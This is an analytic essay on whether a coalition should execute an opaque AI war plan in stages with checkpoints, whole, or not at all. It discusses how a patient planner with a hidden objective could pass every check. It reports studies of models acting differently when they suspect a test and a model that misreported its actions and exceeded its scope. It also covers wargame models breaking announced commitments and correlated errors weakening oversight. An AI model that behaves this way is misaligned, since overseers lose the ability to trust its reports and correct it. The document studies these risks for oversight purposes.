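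Passing all four stages is much weaker evidence than passing four independent tests, since whatever lets a planner through the first checkpoint will probably let it through the others. A commander who treated the stages as independent, each with an even chance of exposing any hidden objective, would multiply the four results together and arrive at a credence of about 0.7% that the planner has one, which is too low by a factor of more than seven.

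### Stakes that grow slowly and losses that stay small

One of two good replies to the objection is that the commander can sometimes arrange the stages so that the planner gains nothing by waiting. Watson, in *Starting Small and Commitment*, studies long-term partnerships in which neither side knows whether the other is trustworthy. The partners decide together how much is at stake, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. In the most efficient arrangements, the stakes start small and grow, and it quickly becomes clear which partners are trustworthy. Two trustworthy partners can establish cooperation however pessimistic they are about each other at first. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, adds that starting small is the only pattern that satisfies a strong condition on renegotiation.

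The waiting condition suggests how fast the stakes at the strait can grow before a planner with a hidden objective prefers to wait. If the plan has a 95% chance of surviving each checkpoint and the coalition notices any betrayal, waiting one more stage benefits the planner only if the next stage offers at least 5% more than the present one. If the stakes grow more slowly, the planner will act in stage 1, so a clean stage 1 is strong evidence that the planner has no hidden objective. But the last of the five stages could then offer only about 23% more than the first. A coalition that starts small to expose such a planner must therefore also finish fairly small, unless it is willing to cancel many plans along the way.

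Watson's partners can choose their stakes, whereas geography and the enemy determine most of what is at stake in the strait. In these models, each side is also uncertain about the other, and the 1999 paper finds qualitative differences between one-sided and two-sided uncertainty. The planner may also look beyond the operation. Suppose it sees an even chance that the coalition will use it in a later, larger war, where acting on its objective would gain it 1,000. Waiting would then be worth 500, more than the 400 available now, and the planner would carry out all five stages honestly. The coalition would reopen the strait but learn nothing about the system before relying on it in the larger war.

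The other reply is that staging limits the harm from a betrayal even if the commander learns nothing about whether the planner is loyal. A shop that empties its tills every hour limits what a dishonest cashier can take, even if the owner never finds out which cashiers are honest. Suppose each of the five stages gives the planner the chance to do 80 units of harm, and the first betrayal ends the plan. Whichever stage the planner chooses, the coalition loses 80 instead of 400. At a 10% credence that the planner will betray the coalition, the staged plan is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 80 = 82, compared with 50 for executing at once.

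The coalition doesn't have to notice every betrayal. If it has a 50% chance of noticing at each stage, a planner that does harm until it is stopped will do about 155 units of harm on average. The plan is still worth between 74 and 75, before subtracting the losses from staging itself.

Military plans often concentrate harm in the last step, as the strait plan does in its strike. The table shows how quickly this concentration shrinks the benefit of staging. It assumes that the planner waits for the stage where betrayal offers it the most, that its first betrayal ends the plan, and that there are no false alarms. The last column gives the largest share of the plan's value that staging can use up and still be better than executing the whole plan at once.

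| Possible harm in stages 1 to 5 | Loss if the plan has a hidden objective | Expected value of the staged plan | Largest share staging can use up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 82 | 36% |
| 20, 30, 50, 100, 200 | 200 | 70 | 22% |
| 5, 10, 15, 20, 350 | 350 | 55 | 6% |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 400 | 400 | 50 | never better |

The strait plan probably resembles the third row most closely. The early stages may also increase the harm possible at the end, because by stage 5 the frigates are gone, the strike aircraft are together at two bases and the cyber access is in place. The coalition could try to rewrite the plan to spread the harm more evenly, for example by attacking the batteries one at a time. But the enemy would move the remaining batteries after the first attack, and the plan might no longer be worth executing.

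### Evidence from AI systems

The objection assumes that the planner knows someone is reviewing it and adjusts its behavior accordingly. There is fairly good evidence that AI systems can do this within a single task.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a joint study of how models behave when they suspect a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, an OpenAI post from March 2026, revisits one of its findings. During part of its training, OpenAI's o3 model underwent reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on tasks meant to improve its abilities. The tasks included no tests of whether it behaved as its developers intended. Yet over this period, the model's written reasoning went from recognising an evaluation in 2% of cases on such tests to 20.6%. On tests of ability,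 the share stayed at zero. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by an Apollo researcher (Hobbhahn, 2025), gives the same percentages but attributes them to a bigger model than o3.

Sometimes this awareness clearly affects what a model does. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model under instructions not to use code for its calculations reasoned that someone could find out if it did, and decided to obey. Apollo tested the effect more directly. Covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed remarks about being in a test from a model's reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none. Hobbhahn says the effect was clear but partial, and nobody fully knows why.

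Checkpoints work poorly against a model that behaves well because it expects to be checked, since a planner will almost certainly recognize a checkpoint as a check. The same awareness would weaken any attempt to tempt the planner with a fake early opportunity.

OpenAI faces almost the same problem as the commander in a test that gives a model a reason to falsify a log. Late in the ability training, the model misbehaved in 95.2% of cases, and reasoning about rewards or oversight appeared in 54.9%. After further training, the released model's rates were 0.7% and 2.7%. The model may have learned to be honest for the right reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI says it is still working on ways to tell the two apart, even though it can read the model's reasoning and run the test as often as it likes. The problem is harder for a commander, who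 has only one war to fight and can't rerun it.

None of this amounts to a lasting hidden objective. The model's reasoning concerned its current task, and the researchers never found it taking on a malicious persona. In one test about seeking power, the rate of misconduct was nearly the same at the end as at the start, even though the model reasoned more and more about oversight. In samples of real use, OpenAI confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns.

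OpenAI's more recent trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had intended to release in October 2026, involved a much less patient system. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to exceed its authorised task without checking back. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping short. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it is difficult to keep a system within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

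For supporters of staging, this is partly encouraging, because OpenAI reviewed the model before the next step and stopped. But a patient system would have passed the same tests, so the case shows only that a review can catch an impatient one. It also shows that a planner's inaccurate account of what it has done can spoil a review even without a hidden objective, because the staff at a checkpoint will depend partly on that account. Outsiders can't tell how bad the problem was. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse on two safety evaluations and that the Journal's report did not name them.

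The closest thing to a direct test of whether models keep their word at low stakes and break it at high ones is a set of simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model announced an intended action and then chose an actual one from a ladder of 30 options, scored from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (strategic nuclear war). Payne counted the action as matching the announcement if the two were within 50 points.

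Claude Sonnet 4 fits the pattern. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the action scored below 200. Between 200 and 500, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced, and above 500, 60% did. Its opponents did not adapt, although they could see its recent record. Payne interprets the early reliability as a deliberate effort to build trust.

The numbers are weaker evidence for that than they look. The lower rungs are mostly 10 points apart, so a model that announced a formal protest (3) and sent troops across the border (50) counts as having kept its word. Most of the upper rungs are 100 points or more apart, so any change of rung there counts as a breach. Payne also appears to group the results by the action taken rather than by the announcement. A low-scoring action can't exceed its announcement by much, but a high-scoring one can, so some of the pattern would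 appear even if the gaps were random. Opponents saw each announcement only after the turn was over, so it could build a reputation but could not mislead anyone about the move it described.

GPT-5.2 may be a weaker example than it first appears. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign that ended in all-out war. Payne writes that the model "weaponized" its reputation. But on the final turn, the campaign it announced and the one it chose both scored 725, and a rule that simulates accidents then raised the action to 1,000. The model's conduct seems to have depended mainly on whether the game had a deadline. Its median peak was 175 in games without one and 900 in games with one. Payne leaves open whether the reversal was intentional.

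That result should worry a commander even if no planner ever waits for a chance to betray him. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently once a deadline made defeat look final, and it may have done so without any plan to betray anyone. Good conduct in the early stages of an operation may be a poor guide to conduct in the last stage, because the last stage puts the system in a new situation.

Payne gave the models roles as rival leaders, one of whom the instructions described as cunning and unpredictable. The models were deceiving an enemy in a game, which is quite different from a planner deceiving its own side. They also mostly explained their moves by their position in the game. When Claude Sonnet 4 announced a score of 175 but acted at 850, it said that its territorial and military position was catastrophic, and did not mention any plan held from the start.

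Researchers have therefore not shown that any of these systems kept a hidden objective from one task to the next, let alone through weeks of an operation. But the strait plan may not require that. If the system writes all five stages on the first day, a hidden objective only has to influence that one planning session, because the harmful step is then already in the document and the system does not need to remember it or keep up a pretence. Asking a fresh copy of the system to review the plan at each checkpoint might not help, because training could have given every copy the same objective. Whether the objective lasts matters more if the system revises the plan during the operation, since it then has to pursue the same end in each revision.

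## The case for doing without stages: execute the plan whole, or refuse it

If a patient planner can pass every checkpoint, the coalition may gain very little for the time and surprise it gives up by executing the plan in stages. The commander could more simply decide whether to trust the plan before the operation begins and then execute all of it, or refuse to execute a plan that nobody on the staff understands.

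### Checking the plan first and then acting fast

Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, come close to arguing for executing the plan whole. Andrew Hill holds a chair at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair is an officer at US Army Cyber Command. They do not discuss staged execution, but they want commanders to act swiftly and confidently on AI plans "even when their underlying genius remains a mystery".

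Hill and Blair argue that the best plans will come from systems that learn by playing against themselves, because such systems are free of human habits and can find moves that people would never consider. In a 2016 Go match, the program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake but that turned out to be pivotal. Hill and Blair expect the same in war, and they expect the most original plans to be the hardest to understand. They think asking a system for an explanation will not help much, because its answer may be a comforting story that has little to do with its calculations. They compare this to telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents. Questioning the system also takes time. In a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study that simulated a crisis over Taiwan, leaders hesitated over AI recommendations while they examined the logic.

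Hill and Blair's historical example is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in the American Civil War. Ulysses S. Grant's attempts to take the city had stalled, so he proposed to abandon his army's supply lines, march between two enemy forces and attack from the rear. The plan broke the accepted rules of warfare. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman predicted disaster but obeyed, and the city fell.

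Vicksburg is a weaker precedent than it looks. Sherman understood Grant's plan and thought it too risky, whereas the coalition's staff doesn't know what the frigates or the relay station are for. Sherman also knew Grant well, as Hill and Blair point out, and had no reason to suspect that Grant wanted anything other than Vicksburg. And we remember the campaign because it worked, while plenty of other plans that looked reckless to a competent general were reckless.

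The Go example has a different problem. AlphaGo could practise under exactly the rules of the real match as many times as its developers liked, whereas the strait planner has practised against a model of the enemy that may be wrong.

Hill and Blair do not ask commanders to trust blindly. They propose two automatic checks before a plan reaches a human, and call both *calibration*, in a different sense from the usual one of matching stated confidence to accuracy. The checks borrow from field artillery:

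- In *calibration by consensus*, several AI systems, built separately and perhaps trained on different data, work on the same problem. Their agreement earns trust, just as a battery fires only when independently calculated firing data match within a tolerance.
- In *calibration by disagreement*, conflicting answers prompt a human to look for a bias, bad data or odd behaviour in one of the systems. The model here is adjustment of fire. Gunners expect the first shells to miss, correct their aim by the size of the miss, and "fire for effect" only when they are confident of hitting the target.

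The second practice actually supports staging. The battery fires a few rounds before it commits the rest, and an observer can see how far the first shell missed. Hill and Blair replace this observation with disagreement between AI systems, none of which has seen how the enemy reacts. The disagreement shows that at least one system is wrong, but not which one. The question then goes to a human who, by Hill and Blair's own account, may be unable to follow either side's reasoning.

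Consensus could also filter out the plans that Hill and Blair most want. If only the best system can find a brilliant plan, the others will propose something more ordinary and the brilliant one will fail the check. The coalition could instead ask the other systems to judge the finished plan, but then they would no longer be starting from scratch, and the first system's framing might influence them.

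### How much agreement proves

Two gun crews who do the same calculation separately will catch each other's arithmetic errors, but not a wrong map reference that both received from the same observer. At the strait, every AI system would likewise probably receive the same intelligence about the batteries, and might well test its ideas in the same simulator.

Suppose, as before, that there is a 20% chance that the strait plan contains a serious mistake and a 10% chance that it has a hidden objective. Three other systems review the plan for mistakes. Each approves every plan without a mistake and one in five plans with one. If they err independently, all three will approve a mistaken plan only 0.8% of the time. So if all three approve the strait plan, the chance that it contains a mistake falls from 20% to about 0.2%.

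Suppose one mistaken plan in ten gets past every reviewer, perhaps because it exploits a flaw in the simulator they share. Each reviewer is still wrong one time in five overall, but three approvals now leave a 2.5% chance of a mistake, about twelve times as high as before. Adding a hundred more reviewers would barely lower that chance.

In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program was for a simplified system that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

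Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models picking at random among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different companies and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model grading others tends to favour those that resemble it.

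This is a problem for calibration by consensus, because a military would want to use the most capable systems. But the evidence comes mainly from questions with known answers, and planning could be different. There are far more ways to write a bad plan than to get a multiple-choice question wrong, so two systems are unlikely to include the same odd detail by chance. If three separately built systems all specified the frigates from that port, the cause would almost certainly be either something true about the region or something wrong in the material they share. The staff could try to tell these apart by giving each system a different simulator. Hill and Blair report no trial of either check.

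Even a perfect check for mistakes would not show whether a plan has a hidden objective. In the example, the three approvals raise the credence in a hidden objective from 10% to about 12%, because the reviewers have eliminated most of the mistaken plans and none of those with a hidden objective. The approvals still raise the expected value of executing the plan at once from 10 units to about 34, before the coalition has moved a ship. So the checks are worth having whether or not the commander also stages the plan.

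The staff might learn a little more about purpose from disagreement. If the other systems draw up their own plans and none moves the frigates, the staff has good reason to look harder at the port. It still would not know whether the first system was more capable than the others or had a different goal.

### Trust from working with the system

Another way to settle trust in advance is to train with the system until its users know it well. Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that people should treat opaque military AI somewhat as handlers treat working dogs. A handler can't see into a dog's mind and knows that it may disobey. But through training and long familiarity, the handler learns what the dog will do and senses when something is wrong. Dog owners often trust their own animals more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about why dogs behave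 as they do. Wood thinks pilots and tank crews get to know their machines in a similar way.

One advantage of this approach is that it puts responsibility clearly on the handler, who has to know when it is ethical and legal to "take off the leash". Another is that it treats trust as having several parts. Wood uses research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people who ask whether they can trust someone may be asking whether that person is reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. According to Wood, testing could show that an opaque system has at least three of these qualities: it is capable if it does its job, reliable if it does so under many conditions, and ethical if it consistently holds back when civilians are at risk.

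Wood leaves out sincerity, which a commander worried about a hidden objective needs most. A dog may misbehave, but it doesn't behave well in training in order to be sent to war. Some AI models already adjust their behaviour when they suspect a test, and an AI planner could come to know its handlers at least as well as they know it.

Campaign planners also get less practice than dog handlers. A staff could run hundreds of exercises with the system but would rarely see a whole plan carried out against a real enemy. Familiarity with the system would probably help most in catching ordinary faults. For example, an officer who has seen fifty of its plans might notice that a new one brings escorts from farther away than any before it.

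### Refusing a plan that nobody can justify

Wood assumes that a system is predictable enough for its users to control its effects, and says that using a fundamentally unpredictable one would be impermissible. The second policy extends this thought to plans, holding that nobody should order a plan if nobody can say why it should work. People will die in stage 5, and whoever gives the order should be able to explain what attacking each target was meant to achieve. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, wants a similar assurance even though he can imagine AI choosing targets. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans must be confident AI will "deliver violence only where we intend".

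There is also an argument from the size of the possible loss. If refusing is worth nothing either way, executing at once is better only when the credence in a hidden objective satisfies

$$p < \frac{V}{V+L}$$

With V at 100 and L at 400, the limit is 20%. It falls to about 9% if L is 1,000 and to about 1% if L is 10,000. A commander who doesn't know what the hidden objective might be can hardly set an upper bound on L.

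The legal case is more specific. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions armed forces must take to protect civilians. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, and most of its allies are parties. Those who plan or decide on an attack must first do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". If several targets would give a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

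Suppose the relay station also carries emergency calls for a nearby town. The staff can confirm that it carries military traffic, which probably makes it a lawful kind of target. But the commander must decide whether cutting off the town's ambulances is excessive in relation to an advantage that nobody can describe. The staff also can't look for a less harmful target with a similar advantage, because they don't know what the advantage is.

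A defender of the plan could reply that the simulation does describe the advantage. It might predict, for instance, that the coalition loses one more ship if the relay station survives. The law doesn't require certainty either. In the Galić case of 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. Commanders also routinely rely on blast models and intelligence they can't check themselves. That is a fair reply, but unlike blast models, which engineers have compared with real explosions, the simulation's prediction about the relay station has not been compared with anything.

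The legal objection also doesn't apply to most of the plan. The treaty defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, so moving tankers and frigates does not require this weighing, although a general duty of constant care for civilians still applies. The objection is strongest against the strike on the relay station. A commander could answer it by dropping that target and accepting a somewhat worse plan, which might still be much better than six weeks and several lost ships. Someone worried about the frigates would still object, but not mainly on legal grounds.

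### Why an abort point is not enough

Article 57 also requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Abort points are a practical way to meet this duty. If a pilot reports a convoy of ambulances beside the relay station halfway through the ninety-minute strike, somebody needs the authority and the means to call off that part of it. This would be almost impossible if the plan launched every missile in the first minute.

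But the duty to suspend an attack is additional to the duties that apply before it. A commander who approves the strike without weighing the military advantage, on the grounds that it can always be stopped, has not made the judgement the law requires when approving it. The strike is also unlikely to reveal that advantage, because in ninety minutes pilots may learn that there are civilians near the target, but they will not learn why the relay station matters.

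The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, also insists on human judgement before force is used. In its April 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it accepted that AI can support military decisions but maintained that people must make the legal judgements. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The strait plan would probably fail that test. But the ICRC has not called for the same ban on planning tools, so its position more clearly supports refusing to let the system decide than refusing the plan.

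### What American policy requires

American policy deals more with stopping weapons than with understanding plans. The Department of Defense issued *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, better known as Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The January 2023 revision left its core unchanged, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The directive requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing, which makes inaction the default in a limited way. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

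These rules resemble tripwires and abort points, but they would hardly affect the strait plan. The directive covers weapons, and a planning system that advises a staff is not a weapon. It also excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not cover software that spread by itself through the radar network in stage 3. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, favours treating the software-driven chain of steps that ends in a strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would require a new definition, which might bring some planning systems under the directive, depending on the wording.

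The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't say how much judgement is appropriate. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the US policy group ARI, describes a hypothetical naval officer who has time to read that a system is 94% confident in a target but no time to ask about the other 6%. Her approval could still satisfy the directive. ARI proposes at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation and the attack, with exceptions for defences against incoming projectiles and longer periods for actions that are hard to reverse. That would help an officer who could judge the target if she had time, but not the strait commander, who can't judge the relay station even with days to think about it.

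On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires the military's AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. It also asks for steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Steerability would address a hidden objective more directly than controllability, if anyone could confirm that a system was steerable. The memorandum also says that no company may be able to disable an AI system that forces depend on, so if the planner misbehaved, its developer could not switch it off without the government's approval.

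No revised directive appears to be public. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a 2 December article on the Pentagon's plans for a new command for drones and robotic weapons, does not mention one. That is weak evidence, because the article was not about the directive. The Pentagon may also have revised the directive without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

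A week after the president's order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hasty revision, and asked what would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or weakened human judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee had just approved its own rules as part of the draft defence bill for 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law and require a way to intervene in or terminate a system's operation. Systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. For an unverifiable plan, the logic would be harder to record reliably than the data, because the system might record reasons that were not its real ones.

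### If the opponent does not refuse

The usual objection to refusing a plan is that the enemy may be less careful. Hill and Blair warn that a commander who rejects plans because they are hard to understand risks losing to an adversary that uses AI. The June memorandum says that America's competitors employ military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", though it gives no examples. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, some senior defence leaders similarly argue that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

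If this is right, refusing is no longer worth zero. Let R be the extra loss that the coalition suffers by refusing when the enemy acts on such plans. Executing at once is now better than refusing if

$$p < \frac{V+R}{V+L}$$

With V at 100, L at 400 and R at 100, the commander should accept up to a 40% chance of a hidden objective, twice the earlier limit. If R were as large as L, no level of suspicion would justify refusal. The reply can be decisive only if R is large, and the people who make it rarely try to estimate R. The coalition can refuse the AI's plan without surrendering the strait, because it still has its own six-week plan.

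The reply also assumes that the enemy's plans work. An enemy that executes plans it can't verify takes the same risks of error and hidden objectives, and some of its operations may fail badly. V also may not stay at 100, because an enemy that has started following an AI planner may behave differently from the one in the simulation.

The enemy can reason the same way. If each side accepts more risk because it expects the other to do so, both may execute plans they would otherwise have refused.

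Even a large R mainly supports using the plan. It counts against stages only if the enemy can exploit the time that reviews take. A day's review after the surveillance flights in stage 1 probably gives the enemy little more than time to lay more mines, but even an hour's review after stage 4 could be too long because the minesweepers would still be in the lane.

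## Whether the steps of a military operation can be undone

An abort point helps only if the coalition can get back to something like its earlier position. In the strait plan, it may be unable to do so even during the first three stages, when nobody fires a shot. The tankers and aircraft that moved in stage 2 can fly home, but the enemy has watched them arrive. If it has dispersed its batteries in response, sending the aircraft home will not put the batteries back where the coalition mapped them.

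### Three senses of reversal

"Reversible" can mean at least three things here:

- A step is *physically* reversible if the forces and equipment can return to where they were.
- It is *informationally* reversible if the opponent has learned nothing from it.
- It is *politically* reversible if no one has answered it, for instance with a counter-move, a protest or a new alliance.

| Stage of the strait plan | Physical | Informational | Political |
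|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Map the mines and batteries | Yes, if no aircraft or drone goes missing | Largely, since the enemy expects surveillance | Probably |
| 2. Move aircraft, supplies and frigates | Yes, within days or weeks | No, the enemy can count the arrivals | Doubtful, since other states have time to respond |
| 3. Gain access to the radar network | Mostly, by deleting the software | Only if the enemy never finds it | Only if the enemy never finds it |
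| 4. Clear a lane through the mines | Slowly, and within range of the batteries | No, the lane shows the route | Unlikely |
| 5. Strike the batteries and the relay station | No | No | No |

Stage 2 is easy to undo physically, but its informational effects cannot be undone, and its political effects may well be permanent too. The frigates can sail back to their port, but another navy may have moved in while they were away. The enemy would learn something even from the withdrawal, perhaps that the coalition had lost its nerve.

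Whether stage 3 can be undone, both informationally and politically, depends on whether the enemy finds the access. The coalition may not know if the enemy has found it, so the commander could call off the plan in the mistaken belief that stage 3 had left no trace.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives a similar list for AI agents that use software tools. According to the paper, an agent can restore a situation exactly only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The condition about authority is easy to overlook in a military plan. For example, a government that let the tankers cross its airspace on the way in might not let them cross it on the way back.

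### Bombers that turned back and missiles that cannot

In 1958 the US Air Force had an abort point in its plans for nuclear war. It feared that a Soviet attack would catch its bombers on the ground, but knew that a warning might be false. Its solution, set out in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, was to launch the bombers before deciding whether to attack. Crews were to turn for home at a given point on their route unless they received a "go" word. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* adds that crews who received the order still had to check it with their base before continuing.

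Bombers turned back unless they received the "go" word, so a broken radio could not start a war. But in tests the word reached 95% of the aircraft, which means that about one bomber in twenty would have gone home from a war the president had ordered. A false alarm in a staged plan causes the same kind of loss, because it stops forces that should have continued.

The chief of staff wrote that the scheme would put part of the force in the air "without the slightest risk" if the alert proved false. That was roughly true in the physical sense, but in April 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the United Nations about American bombers flying towards its frontiers with atomic and hydrogen bombs. The UN Security Council's *817th Meeting* (1958) records that the Soviet Union first vetoed an American proposal for an Arctic inspection zone, which every other member supported. A Soviet resolution against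 the flights then failed by nine votes to one, with Sweden abstaining.

The American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, dismissed the complaint as an attempt to keep the bombers on the ground, where a surprise attack could destroy them. He may have been partly right about the motive, but the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records President Eisenhower's similar concern that the Soviets might mistake an American flight over their territory for the start of a nuclear war and react. The bombers' flights had provoked a political response even though no bomber had attacked anything. The United States did not stop the flights, and from September to December 1958 it kept armed B-52s continuously in the air on a route over Canada and Greenland, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

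Missiles had no such abort point. The chief of staff warned in the same memorandum that missiles launched on a false alarm "could not be turned back". Engineers used a device to destroy test missiles that went off course in flight, but Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and the land-based missiles, refused to fit it to operational missiles. It feared that the Soviets might find a way to blow them all up in flight, according to a passage by Eric Schlosser in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*.

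Frankel (1990), a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* that this objection had an answer. He pointed out that a 1971 agreement already obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to make every effort to destroy a missile launched by mistake. He proposed that sensors report every launch to a control centre, which would send a destruct code by satellite to any missile launched without authorisation. He calculated that a 12-watt transmitter would be powerful enough.

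It was harder to prove to the other side that the abort had worked. Disarming the warhead in flight would be cheapest, but the target country would still see a missile coming and might retaliate before it landed. Frankel noted that a country could even fake a conventional explosion. He therefore considered a very small nuclear explosion near the top of the missile's path, which the other side could confirm by its X-rays. A force may need to hide other reversals. In the strait plan, the coalition can cleanly undo its access to the radar network only while the enemy doesn't know about that access.

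Frankel proposed several safeguards against an enemy using the destruct code. The code would be a random 32-bit number, with about four billion possible values, and the missile would accept only a few attempts. Even with 100 guesses, an enemy would have about one chance in 43 million of finding it. Several centres could each hold part of a code, so a spy in one could not steal it all. As a last resort, a president who had irrevocably decided on war could send a "disable code", which would make the missile ignore the destruct code. Nobody could then restore the mechanism remotely.

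The disable code removes the abort point. That makes sense for Frankel's purpose, because he was worried about launches that nobody had ordered. With an unverifiable plan, the commander does order the attack, and the danger may be in the plan itself. Disabling the abort mechanism just before the strike would keep the enemy from using it, but would also prevent the coalition from stopping the strike if the plan turned out to have a hidden objective.

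Any signal that can halt the strait plan has the same weakness. The enemy could try to imitate an order to stop. If the aircraft instead turn back unless they hear an order to continue, the enemy could jam that order. Frankel's replies might make imitation very unlikely, but they do much less against jamming.

An abort mechanism can also tempt people to start an operation. Frankel thought that having about 20 more minutes to assess a warning would make it more credible that a country would launch its missiles before the enemy's arrived. He mentioned the worry that a president might use the mechanism to "play chicken", though he found it unrealistic. StrategyPage (2001) reported that former senator Sam Nunn revived the idea of self-destruct devices a decade later. At the strait, a commander might approve stage 4 because there is a way to stop it, without asking what stopping would involve.

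### The German mobilisation of 1914

Kaiser Wilhelm II signed the order to mobilise on 1 August 1914, and German History in Documents and Images' *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)* gives its text. The army planned to attack France first. That same day, hoping France might stay out of the war, the Kaiser asked the chief of the General Staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke said it was impossible. In HistoryNet's version, he told the Kaiser that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised" and that the result would be a disorganised mob without supplies.

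Others have disputed this ever since Moltke's memoirs appeared. General von Staab, who had run the railway division, took the claim as an insult to his office and wrote a book to refute it. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, Staab calculated that if he had been given notice on 1 August, he could have had four of the seven armies in the east by 15 August. HistoryNet claims that the staff had prepared an eastern plan as carefully as the western one, but *Railroads During Mobilization* says the General Staff had dropped its alternative deployment plans in 1913 to concentrate on the west.

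These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An eastern plan could have existed on paper but been at least a year out of date. Staab had a reputation to defend and worked out his timetable after the war, without the pressure of a crisis. His scheme also left three armies in the west, whereas the Kaiser had asked about sending the whole army east. Moltke may have been right that he could not turn the whole army round in good order, but wrong to leave the impression that he could redirect none of it.

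Mobilisation was hard to reverse politically as well, because it included attacks. One division had to seize Luxembourg before dawn on the first day so that later trains could use its railways, and two armies needed Liège, in neutral Belgium, by the fourth day. German troops entered Belgium three days after the Kaiser signed the mobilisation order, and Britain declared war.

The Kaiser relied on the man responsible for the plan to tell him whether anyone could change it. The coalition could avoid this, at least when judging whether the operation can be physically reversed. Before stage 2, it could ask the officers who run its ports and tankers how long a withdrawal would take, and have them write the orders for it. The officers can estimate the time without knowing why the plan works.

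### How abort costs change the calculation

The earlier formula for a staged plan left out the abort cost, except in a brief example. Let A be the average loss each time the coalition halts. It halts when the checkpoints catch a hidden objective, which has probability pd, or raise a false alarm on a plan without one, which has probability (1 − p)f. The staged plan is then worth

$$(1-p)(1-f)(1-c)V - p(1-d)L - A\,[pd + (1-p)f]$$

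Staging is better than executing at once, which is worth (1 − p)V − pL, if

$$c < \frac{pdL - (1-p)fV - A\,[pd + (1-p)f]}{(1-p)(1-f)V}$$

The top line is the harm that staging prevents, minus both the value of good plans lost to false alarms and the average loss from aborting. The bottom line is the value of the good plans that survive the checkpoints.

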